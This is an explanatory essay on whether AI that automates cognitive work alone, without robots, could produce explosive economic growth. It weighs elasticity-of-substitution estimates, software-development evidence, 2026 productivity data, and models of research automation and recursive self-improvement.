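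In their 2021 paper on the J-curve, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such investments in software and computer hardware would put American total factor productivity about 16 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. Even if all of this large correction had built up over the twenty years to 2017, it would add less than 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth.

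Both accounts predict that productivity gains from computers will be delayed rather than capped. They fit the boom of 1995 to 2004 well, since it came after firms had had years to reorganise. They fit the following years less well, because many firms had already rebuilt their work around computers by 2004, yet growth returned to its old rate. Defenders can reply that productivity growth during electrification also came in more than one wave, so the slowdown does not prove that the gains were over.

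Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, apply both ideas to AI. They argue that most organisations use AI to speed up single tasks within procedures designed for people, so a faster draft still waits for the same approval. The large gains would come from redesigning the procedures. They blame the delay mainly on institutional problems, such as unclear liability when an AI agent makes a mistake, and on data in forms that machines can't use reliably. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools and benefits if customers believe the big gains are still ahead. Their argument doesn't depend on new robots, and AI might reorganise an office faster than manufacturers could replace their buildings, since AI can do some of the redesign.

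### What computers earn

The remaining explanation is the bottleneck argument, which holds that computers made some tasks very cheap but the tasks they couldn't do held output back. Jones and Tonetti support it with data on the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. In American private business, this share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Firms bought far more computing but spent a smaller share of their budgets on it, as a σ below 1 predicts.

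A low σ alone, however, doesn't explain the size of the fall. Suppose computing became twenty times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000. With σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to about 0.5 percent. To get the actual 3.0 percent with no new uses, σ would have to be about 0.88. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms keep giving computers new tasks, and each one offsets part of the fall. The chart therefore fits either a low σ with many new uses or a higher σ with few, and these imply very different caps on output.

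The increase in the late 1990s happened even though prices were also falling quickly. Firms were putting shops, catalogues and correspondence online, and for a few years these new uses raised demand faster than prices fell. AI could go through a similar phase, so a rise in its share of income over the next several years would not refute the bottleneck argument.

Another problem with applying this evidence to physical labor is that many of the tasks that limited the value of computers were cognitive. People still had to decide what to calculate, write the letter, and persuade the client. Because the falling share measures how poorly computing replaced this mixture of human work, much of it done at a desk, it doesn't isolate how well cognitive work as a whole can replace the work of electricians and nurses.

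### Narrow steps and whole jobs

Suppose a market report takes ten hours, one for each of ten steps. A spreadsheet that makes five of the steps instant cuts the time to five hours, so an analyst can write twice as many reports. With nine steps automated, the analyst can write ten times the original number. When a machine does the tenth step too, the number of reports depends only on computing power and not on analysts, so automating the last step matters more than automating the first nine.

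Computers automated some steps of nearly every cognitive job but seldom all of them. Radiology shows how much the remaining steps can matter. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a machine could do their whole job.

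An AI that did whole cognitive jobs would remove the weak links within cognitive work that limited what computers could achieve. It would also affect a much larger part of the economy. Cognitive labor earns about a third of GDP, while computers never earned much more than 4 percent of business income, so in growth accounting an equal percentage improvement in cognitive labor would initially add nearly eight times as much to output. For both reasons, the modest effect of computers is poor evidence that AI's effect will be modest.

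The comparison is stronger in two other respects. Until AI can finish a job without help, the people who check and correct it will limit the gains, much as people limited the gains from computers. If AI can later finish whole jobs, physical work could limit output in the same way. Computers don't show how severe that bottleneck would be, because no earlier technology has made cognitive work as a whole abundant.

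### More code, few more releases

Software development is the best place to observe these limits today, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools, and compared each new user of these tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

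The effect shrank at each stage between typing code and releasing a product:

| What they counted | Amount after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and his co-authors explain this with weak links, since people still had to review the code and manage releases. The pattern implies a σ of about 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At that value, the cap formula implies that if writing code made up half the cost of software, making it instant and free would raise output by only 26 percent, as long as people did no more of the other work than before.

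That σ may be too low. AI tools often write longer code than a person would, and programmers can split the same work into more commits, so lines and commits probably overstate the increase in useful work. If the true increase was smaller, less of it failed to reach releases. The study is also observational, and developers might adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project. However, the researchers matched users on their earlier activity and found no similar jump when they ran the same test on non-AI tools.

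All the bottlenecks in that table are cognitive. Reviewing a change and deciding whether to release it can both be done remotely, and a better AI could take them over. The newer tools have already made some progress. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent, and the agents that work alongside programmers raised them by 20 percent. Agents working alone appear to have added almost nothing to releases so far, even though they raised the number of commits. The findings are good evidence that weak links hold back output now, but they don't show that physical work is the weak link.

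A different limit appeared after software was released. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that developers had launched more new apps since mid-2025, with the sharpest rises on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and a growing share of them didn't attract even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or customers may need longer to find them. Customers' time is also limited, and neither smarter AI nor better robots would add to it. This limit matters less for software that firms write for their own use, which the study doesn't cover.

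Other estimates of AI's effect on programming vary widely. Daniotti and colleagues found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Experienced programmers accounted for all of the gain, although beginners used AI for more of their code. The estimate predates most of the agents behind the larger effects on GitHub.

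Investors expect much more. Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two co-authors inferred these expectations from the share prices of firms that depend on programmers but don't sell software or chips. Mukherjee reports in *The AI productivity boom has begun* that they found AI had raised the expected value of software engineering by the same amount as a permanent 32.6 percent rise in its productivity would. The estimate covers November 2022 to December 2025 and measures investors' expectations, which were often wrong in the dot-com years.

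### Productivity figures in 2026

National statistics so far show a moderate improvement. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* reports that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, above the 2.8 percent economists had forecast. Quarterly figures fluctuate, so growth over the previous year is a better guide. It was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

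Averages over longer periods show more of a change. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The current rate is still well below the pace of the dot-com boom, and about a tenth of what explosive growth would require. The figures also change after publication. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the average for the current period from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, mainly because it had overestimated the hours people worked in 2024 and 2025.

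AI probably did not cause much of the improvement, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT appeared. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board economists, concludes that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The economists nevertheless think large and lasting effects are likely, which is close to what David would have predicted.

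With σ below 1, cheaper machine work should raise labor's share of output unless firms also automate new tasks. Instead, labor's share fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Firms may be automating new tasks fast enough to outweigh the effect of cheaper machine work, or profits may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI.

The clearest sign that AI may be raising productivity comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. Output per worker there grew by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's average since 2010 was 7.7 percent. The post says only that AI may be responsible, and new data centers could explain part of the growth. A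 data center produces a great deal with few employees, so opening more of them raises the sector's output per worker even if AI makes nobody else more productive.

Even if AI caused all of the extra 6 percentage points, the effect on the whole economy would be small. The information sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers and produces roughly 5 percent of American GDP, so the acceleration would add about 0.3 percentage points to national productivity growth.

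## How much output rises if only remote work is automated

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett estimates that the American economy would probably grow to more than ten times its present size if AI did all remote work while people kept doing the rest. Jones and Tonetti calculate that automating all cognitive work would make it only 18 percent larger. They agree with Barnett that this work makes up about a third of the economy, and all three use versions of the CES function, so their results must differ because of their other assumptions.

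### Two estimates from one formula

Barnett multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and assumes that half of the people AI displaces move to on-site work. Output about doubles in his pessimistic case, where σ is 0.5, and rises more than tenfold in his optimistic case, where σ is 10. He finds the optimistic case more likely. Jones and Tonetti instead make cognitive tasks infinitely productive, leave all other tasks as they are, and set σ at 0.3.

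When σ is 0.5 or lower, a hundred times as much remote work raises output almost as much as an infinite amount would. Barnett's pessimistic case and Jones and Tonetti's calculation therefore both reduce to the earlier formula for the cap on output, where s is the automated work's original share of income:

Y*/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With a remote share s of one third and σ at 0.3, output rises to 1.19 times its old level (Jones and Tonetti report 1.18). Barnett's share of 34 percent also gives 1.19, so the difference between the two shares has almost no effect. Raising σ to 0.5 increases the result to 1.52, and also moving half of the displaced workers into non-remote work increases it to 1.9, which is roughly the doubling Barnett reports. The higher σ and the movement of workers therefore account for about equal parts of the gap between 1.19 and 1.9.

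The next table keeps the share at one third and assumes that nobody moves:

| σ | Output with 1,000 times as much remote work | Output with unlimited remote work | Yearly growth if the thousandfold increase took ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.92 | 3.38 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 38 | 19% |

As σ approaches 1, output can stay far below the cap even after a very large increase in remote work. At σ = 0.9, the cap is 38 times the initial output, but a thousandfold increase in remote work raises output only 5.9-fold. At σ = 1, the same increase raises output exactly tenfold. Without help from displaced workers or better technology, a thousandfold increase in remote work therefore raises output tenfold only if σ is about 1 or more.

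The exact value of σ matters less once it is above 1. With Barnett's other assumptions and 100 times as many remote workers, output rises 12-fold if σ is 1.5, 17-fold if it is 2 and 31-fold if it is 10. With 1,000 times as many workers and σ at 10, it rises about 300-fold, so "more than tenfold" is a cautious summary of his optimistic case. Someone who doubts that σ is as high as 10 could assume it is 2 and still expect a transformed economy. The dispute is mostly about whether σ is above or below 1.

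The supply of computer chips also matters much more if σ is high. Barnett assumes that each digital worker needs 10^14 calculations per second. He estimates that ten billion of them, about 180 times the number of Americans whose work is remote by his measure, would need roughly 250 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full efficiency. He thinks the world could have that much computing power in the early 2030s. Erdil and Besiroglu use 10^15 calculations per second, based on the human brain, which would raise the requirement to 2.5 billion chips. If σ is 0.5, a shortage of chips would hardly matter, because ten times as much remote work already raises output by 43 percent, and no amount of remote work could raise it by more than 50 percent.

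### What displaced workers add

In the restaurant with one desk worker and two cooks, if σ is 0.5, unlimited desk work raises output to 1.5 times its old level, or to 2.25 times if the desk worker moves to cooking. The move multiplies maximum output by 1.5 at any σ below 1, because output is proportional to cooking once desk work is unlimited.

Physical workers also need tools, vehicles and buildings. In Jones and Tonetti's example, cognitive labor, physical labor and capital each earn about a third of GDP. If every cognitive worker moved to physical work and the amount of capital stayed the same, physical labor would double. Output would then double at σ = 0.5, instead of rising to 2.25 times its old level, and would rise by 48 percent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti's 18 percent figure is low partly because displaced workers stay idle in their calculation.

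Erdil and Besiroglu give a general version of this calculation. They suppose that AI cheaply automates all but a fraction f of tasks, and that every input in the economy moves to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of:

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks not automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 1.8 | 2.25 | 5.1 |
| Half | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| A quarter | 7.2 | 16 | 256 |
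| A tenth | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that explosive growth doesn't require full automation, highlighting the hundredfold rise in output that occurs when a tenth of tasks remain unautomated and σ is 0.5. But automating only cognitive work would leave about two thirds of tasks, and output would then rise only 2.25-fold at the same σ. To get down to a tenth, machines would have to take over most physical work too. The hundredfold result is good evidence that a few hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that such growth could happen without robots.

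They also listed reasons to distrust the larger numbers. The formula assumes unlimited input on the automated tasks, but if AI added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They also had no good information about f.

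### The evidence for a high σ

Barnett bases his high σ mainly on the COVID-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. If 5 percent of workers were remote beforehand, another 33 percent switched, and everyone earned the same, the CES function predicts a fall of about 32 percent with a σ of 0.5, but only 5 percent with a σ of 10. When Barnett fitted the function to American data since 2008, he got a σ of 12.9, though he advises taking the exact value "with a huge grain of salt".

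A more basic problem than the precision of that number is that the calculation treats an accountant doing the same accounts from home as remote work replacing on-site work. The tasks that moved home were also the easiest to move, so they are poor evidence about cleaning or surgery. Government payments supported the economy during the switch, which made it look less harmful than it was. Barnett himself notes that GDP may have missed a loss of quality when, for example, doctors saw patients by video.

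He also considers whether GDP fell only a little because people could always have done much more of their work remotely. He argues that this would not affect his conclusion, because AI could then take over a larger share of work. But it would greatly affect the size of the gain. If the remote share were 60 percent and σ were 0.5, unlimited remote work would raise output to 2.5 times its old level, or 4.4 times if half of the displaced workers moved to non-remote work. Those gains are large, but far smaller than the 31-fold or 300-fold rises that a σ of 10 implies.

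His second source of evidence is the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labor. One review collected 682 estimates from 72 studies. Most were between 1 and 3, but the reviewers thought the true value was closer to 4 because journals seemed to favor lower estimates. However, a high elasticity could come largely from substitution between workers who all have to be on site, as when a hospital gives nurses some of the work that doctors used to do.

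Barnett takes his pessimistic value of 0.5 from studies of food and other goods. He reasons that food must be unusually hard to replace, since no number of refrigerators will help a starving person. But that elasticity describes what households buy, not how firms produce things, and researchers often choose 0.5 to make a model work instead of measuring it. It is also unclear why food should set the lower limit, since legal advice can no more replace a plumber when a pipe bursts than a refrigerator can replace food.

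### The evidence for a low σ

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity σ of 0.3 on studies of capital and labor. They regard the figures in those studies as upper limits, so they could defend a lower value. Bayesian Investor says a later version of their work uses 0.2. With that value, automating cognitive work would raise output by only 11 percent. Bayesian Investor also observes that the slow growth Jones predicts comes almost entirely from the low elasticity rather than from the pace of automation.

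Other economists read the capital–labor evidence differently. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study of the American economy that gives a plausible range for σ of 0.45 to 0.87. For a one-third share, the cap is 1.19 at σ = 0.3 and about 15 at σ = 0.87. Nearly all the estimates put σ below 1, but they vary widely in how far below.

They also measure the wrong pair of inputs. If a construction company finds it hard to replace roofers with machines, that is evidence about automating physical work. It doesn't show how many fewer roofers a building might need with better planning.

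Kording and Marinescu set σ to 0.6, the middle of the range for capital and labor in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labor resembles the intelligence input. That may be reasonable for an assembly line that people supervise, but it fits nursing badly, because nurses do both the thinking and the physical work. At σ = 0.6, the cap for a one-third share is 1.84, more than four times the gain that Jones and Tonetti calculate. The best argument for a σ below 1 is therefore indirect, and the argument for any particular value in that range is even weaker.

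### A high σ that doesn't last

Even a correct estimate of today's σ could be misleading, because σ may change as remote work becomes more plentiful. A critic made this point in a reply to Barnett in March 2025, using an imaginary economy with two kinds of firm. Accounting firms produce 34 percent of output and spend three quarters of their budgets on remote work. Building firms produce the rest and spend a quarter of theirs on it. Neither can replace much of its on-site work with remote work, since σ within each firm is 0.01. But customers switch easily between accounting and building, with an elasticity of 44.

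The economy's overall σ is a weighted average of these elasticities. It starts at about 10, the same value as in Barnett's optimistic case. When remote work gets cheaper, accounting becomes cheaper relative to building, so customers buy more accounting in place of building and output rises quickly. Once almost all spending goes to accounting, customers have little building left to replace. Further growth is then limited by the on-site work that accounting firms still need, and the overall σ falls below 1.

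At the start, a dollar of output requires 58 cents of on-site work on average, but a dollar of accounting requires only 25 cents. If remote work becomes free and all on-site workers move to accounting firms, the economy can produce at most 0.58/0.25, or about 2.3, times as much as before. With a constant σ of 10, output would instead rise without limit.

An elasticity of 44 is unrealistic, because it implies that customers regard an audit as a near-perfect replacement for a brick wall. The critic needed it to make the overall σ start at 10, so 2.3 is not an estimate of the real cap. In another version, accounting firms spend only 1 percent of their budgets on on-site work, and output rises about fiftyfold. The two versions suggest that the value of σ today matters less than how little physical work the industries people switch to could operate with. The pandemic offers almost no evidence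 on this, because it was too short for the economy to rebuild itself around the industries that need the least physical work.

The relationship between AI and workers could also change in the other direction, from AI complementing workers to easily replacing them. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE, Epoch AI's larger model of AI and growth, called its fixed substitution parameter a "significant limitation". He gave the example of AI that at first makes experienced employees more valuable by doing routine tasks, but later becomes good enough to manage or replace them.

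Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, to Jones and Tonetti's model. This could speed up growth over time, but it would not by itself change the 18 percent figure, which already assumes infinite productivity in every cognitive task. Digital workers could raise that figure only if they took over some of the other two thirds of the economy.

### Why extra intelligence stops helping

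Kording told Penn Today that a smarter person might restack a pile of books faster by planning the order better, but that moving each book by hand would still take some minimum time. He and Marinescu call this limit intelligence saturation. Intelligence reduces waste in the use of physical resources such as arms, trucks and ovens, and once no waste is left, more intelligence doesn't increase output.

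Kording and Marinescu build this idea into a nested model, in which the outputs of two CES-type functions become the inputs of a third. Physical output comes from workers and physical capital, with σ at 0.6. Intelligence comes from workers and AI, which replace each other much more readily, with σ at 2.2. The third function combines physical output and intelligence into total output, again with σ at 0.6. Workers move freely between the sectors until wages are equal.

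Returns to AI diminish in two places. Doubling all the inputs to intelligence raises the amount of intelligence by about 92 percent, a figure the researchers base on professional services firms. Returns diminish mostly in the third function, where σ is below 1, so even unlimited intelligence can raise output only to a fixed multiple of physical output.

With the researchers' baseline settings, about three quarters of income goes to intelligence before any automation. Unlimited intelligence therefore raises output eightfold at a given level of physical output, and moving all workers to the physical sector raises physical output 2.3-fold. Together, these effects put maximum output at about eighteen times that of an economy with no automated intelligence work. That maximum is still about six times the output of an economy that has plenty of AI and has automated 14 percent of such work (the researchers'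 rough estimate for 2018).

Kording and Marinescu chose the weights of the two sectors to illustrate a pattern in wages and did not estimate them from data, so these multiples are not forecasts. Still, the multiples undercut the conclusion that intelligence saturation rules out very fast growth. If output rose sixfold in a decade, it would grow by almost 20 percent a year before leveling off. Saturation does rule out unlimited growth from intelligence alone, but how much output grows first depends on weights that nobody has measured.

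The researchers also cite evidence about individuals. In one study, cognitive ability among the top 3 percent of earners was slightly lower at higher incomes. A long-running study of children with very high IQs found that most did reasonably well but few became outstanding, and the study had turned away two future Nobel laureates based on its selection test. This is weak evidence about AI because it compares people who differ modestly in test scores and live in the same economy, whereas the dispute is about the effect of increasing the total supply of cognitive work a hundredfold or more.

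### What happens to wages

In Kording and Marinescu's first simulation, the amount of AI stays fixed and large while it takes over more and more intelligence tasks. Wages first rise because cheap intelligence makes physical workers more productive, then fall because displaced office workers compete for physical jobs. In the same interview, Marinescu compares this competition to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

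With the baseline settings, wages rise as long as total output grows by a larger percentage than the number of physical workers. If output grew by 20 percent and the physical workforce by 30 percent, wages would fall by about 12 percent. In the model, automation can lower wages only if it pushes a growing share of workers into physical jobs, so economists can watch for that shift. Kording and Marinescu cite early American evidence that it had not happened by 2025.

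In a second set of simulations, AI takes five years to automate all intelligence tasks, and the quantity of AI grows both during and after this transition. If the quantity doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly. Wages fall during the transition only when this slower growth is combined with an elasticity of substitution of 1.33 between the two sectors. With that same elasticity, wages can keep rising without limit after the transition because there is no saturation.

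A high σ therefore raises output but can hurt workers while automation is under way. If online services easily replace restaurants and classrooms, the economy can grow faster, but displaced office workers will find fewer well-paid physical jobs to move into. The wage results leave out the cost of changing jobs and treat all workers as identical, so they probably understate how much some people would lose even if the average wage rose.

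The ceiling on output and the downward pressure on wages both depend on the assumption that physical capital doesn't grow. With the baseline settings, doubling the stock of buildings, vehicles and equipment would raise the ceiling by about half, and wages would also peak at a higher level. Kording and Marinescu expect firms to invest more in physical capital as workers arrive, since each extra worker makes the equipment more valuable. They favor subsidizing this investment and slowing automation to allow time for it, although slower automation would delay the gains in output.

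## Faster research without robots

Those calculations assume that technology stays the same. If it improves, the ceilings on output rise, even when people still do every physical task. The strongest argument that cognitive automation is enough is therefore that it could speed up research. A nurse can turn only one patient at a time, but a better method of turning patients can help every nurse at once. AI also looks unusually applicable to research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite a comparison of eleven groups of occupations in which language models could affect the work of scientists and researchers the most.

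If AI did nearly all of that work, better tools, building methods and medicines would arrive sooner, and each builder, cook and nurse would produce more without a robot. Growth could then stay high for as long as new ideas kept coming, which would depend on how quickly they get harder to find.

### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that says how much new technology a given research effort yields. A standard version is:

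g = δE^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, E is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder, so the same effort produces slower growth.

In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one third for this ratio, from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, research effort would have to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent a year.

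The table uses the function to show the effect of a sudden, permanent jump in research effort. It sets λ at 1 and β at 3, which gives the ratio of one third, and assumes technology grows by 1 percent a year before the jump.

| Research effort | Technology after 10 years | Growth rate by then | Technology after 30 years | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.09 | 0.8% | 1.24 | 0.5% |
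| 10 times | 1.6 | 2.5% | 2.2 | 1.0% |
| 100 times | 3.1 | 3.2% | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 times | 6.7 | 3.3% | 9.7 | 1.1% |

A thousandfold jump in research effort gives average growth of about 21 percent a year for a decade, but most of the gain comes early. By the tenth year, growth falls to about 3 percent, hardly faster than after a hundredfold jump. A single big jump in research effort therefore acts much like a level effect, though possibly a very large one.

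Fast growth lasts only if research effort keeps multiplying. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If research effort doubled at that pace, a ratio of one third would eventually bring technology growth above 30 percent a year. So growth can be explosive even with steep diminishing returns while the doubling lasts, but continuing it requires building chip factories, data centers and power plants.

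### Automating research but not production

Trammell and Korinek compare an economy that automates only research with one that automates production. In the research-only economy, people still make the goods, and output rises in proportion to technology. Some of the extra output goes into more computers, which do more research. A 1 percent rise in technology therefore raises research effort by 1 percent, which raises the pace of discovery by λ percent. But ideas also become harder to find, which lowers the pace by β percent. Growth accelerates without limit only if λ is greater than β.

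With the ratio at one third, that condition fails by a wide margin. If the population kept growing by 1 percent a year, automated research would still raise long-run technology growth from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year, after a burst of faster progress while large numbers of computers were being added to research.

The ratio could be higher for AI than for human researchers. Human researchers communicate slowly, while AI developers can build one large system that shares information internally. Developers can also copy their best model, whereas adding human researchers tends to bring in less able ones. One study that corrected for this found a ratio near 0.6. In semiconductors the ratio may be about 5, because chips improved about five times as fast as the research workforce grew, but counting help from other industries would lower this estimate.

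Automated research might also disappoint for several reasons. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, so adding researchers can speed them up only so much. Engineers learn partly from products in use, so a million virtual engineers may have too little to learn from if the rest of the economy grows slowly. If each invention makes the last one obsolete within months, inventors may also invest less because they have little time to earn back their costs. Trammell and Korinek mention one model in which automating part of research slows growth for this reason.

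Automating production has a much more reliable effect. If each machine can build another machine every year, the number of machines doubles annually without any new ideas. Scarce land and minerals slow this down less than one might expect. Natural resources account for under 5 percent of income. If machines accounted for the other 95 percent, growth would settle at about twenty times the rate of technological progress, compared with about one and a half times when capital accounts for a third.

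This result gives little support to the view that transformative AI doesn't need robots. Machines that build more machines have to mine, haul and assemble, so the reliable route to explosive growth includes automating physical labor. Whether automating research alone would be enough depends on parameters that economists have estimated only for human researchers.

### Two feedback loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more favorable result for cognitive automation. It models two feedback loops. In the technological loop, several research sectors make one another more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome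 diminishing returns.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for growth to accelerate by itself. It uses a matrix with a row and a column for everything that accumulates, such as software quality and the stock of chips. Each entry is the percentage by which yearly additions to the row's quantity rise when the column's quantity rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1.

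In a hypothetical example with two sectors, a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6 percent and chip research by 0.5 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6 percent and software research by 0.5 percent. Neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1, so a model that treats each sector separately would show no sustained acceleration. But when both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent. The eigenvalue is 1.1, so additions to the stock of technology grow faster than the stock itself, and growth keeps accelerating.

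Davidson and colleagues simulated what happens when AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. In their simulation, which is calibrated to recent AI trends, output becomes infinite within six years (a singularity). Infinite output is impossible in reality, so the result is best read as very fast growth that continues until something outside the model stops it.

AI could automate 5 percent of tasks in most sectors without robots, since about 34 percent of American work tasks are remote by Barnett's count. That automation adds little by itself. In Trammell and Korinek's simpler model, which has one research sector and lets capital replace labor to a limited extent, an explosion requires λ/β to exceed labor's share of income, about two thirds. Automating 5 percent of labor's tasks would lower that threshold only from 0.67 to 0.63. The explosion in the simulation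 therefore probably depends much more on software research and on how strongly it helps everything else.

Continued acceleration is harder to reconcile with an economy without robots. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. When σ is below 1, the automated share of tasks has to keep rising for growth to keep accelerating. After AI had taken over the remote third, any further rise would have to come from automating physical work.

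It is also uncertain whether software research can sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to start a self-sustaining acceleration. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise has increased productivity by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and this effect seems to be growing.

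Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is somewhat more optimistic. In his model, AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task and, at the same time, do them with less computing power. If it only became more efficient, the tasks left to people would limit progress, and if it only became more capable, a fixed number of chips would have to cover ever more tasks. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency about 1.07 times, just above the 1 that an explosion requires, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52.

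With chips and human researchers held fixed, an explosion occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so the real-world chance is lower if that need tightly limits research.

Research inside AI companies might also speed up without a matching rise in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI might become very good at making code run faster, where a computer can check every answer, while improving slowly at work whose results take months to judge.

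### Bottlenecks inside research

Research also consists of tasks, so the weak-link argument applies to it. Benjamin Jones, who wrote the earlier task model with Aghion and Charles Jones, develops this argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In the paper, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. When one task becomes cheap, the laboratory spends the savings on the others.

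Machines and other non-labor inputs take about a third of research spending. If σ between research tasks is 0.5 and every task that machines now do becomes infinitely productive, progress speeds up only 2.25-fold. If AI can improve just half of those tasks, because the rest involve telescopes, buildings or materials, the gain is 44 percent. Larger gains require AI to take over work that researchers do now:

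| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Fastest possible progress, σ = 0.5 | Fastest possible progress, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 27 times |
| 75% | 36 times | 216 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 3,375 times |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold. With σ at 0.5, AI cannot do this until it takes over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however productive it is at the tasks it performs. Beyond that point, the more tasks AI performs, the less productive it has to be at them. At 60 percent of tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive to reach the tenfold mark, and at 80 percent about 10 times.

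These multiples describe the initial acceleration. The long-run gain is smaller if ideas keep getting harder to find. But the table suggests that research could speed up enormously even if people still did a tenth of it, so a few laboratory tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent a large speedup.

The value of σ again matters greatly. Benjamin Jones relies partly on a study he co-wrote, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about 0.5. But that study varied the people on research teams, not the machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. He also points to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, an important step in designing drugs. It does this vastly better than earlier methods, yet it has not made drug design as a whole vastly faster.

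There are also bottlenecks outside the laboratory. If research sped up tenfold in software but not in construction or nursing, the economy would gain much less than if it sped up in all three, because spending would shift toward the sectors that had improved least. The simple idea production function omits this effect because it represents technology as a single number that raises every sector's productivity equally.

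### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei accepts much of this reasoning but expects a faster result. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists do for labor or land. This means asking how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. An air force with plenty of pilots and no planes gains nothing from another pilot, and very high intelligence may likewise be limited by a shortage of the things it works with.

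He names several sources of delay. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and experiments often have to follow one another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where physicists can't choose between theories without results from new accelerators. Some systems are too chaotic for even a very intelligent forecaster to predict far ahead. Laws, clinical trial rules and people's habits slow progress, and the laws of physics set some absolute limits.

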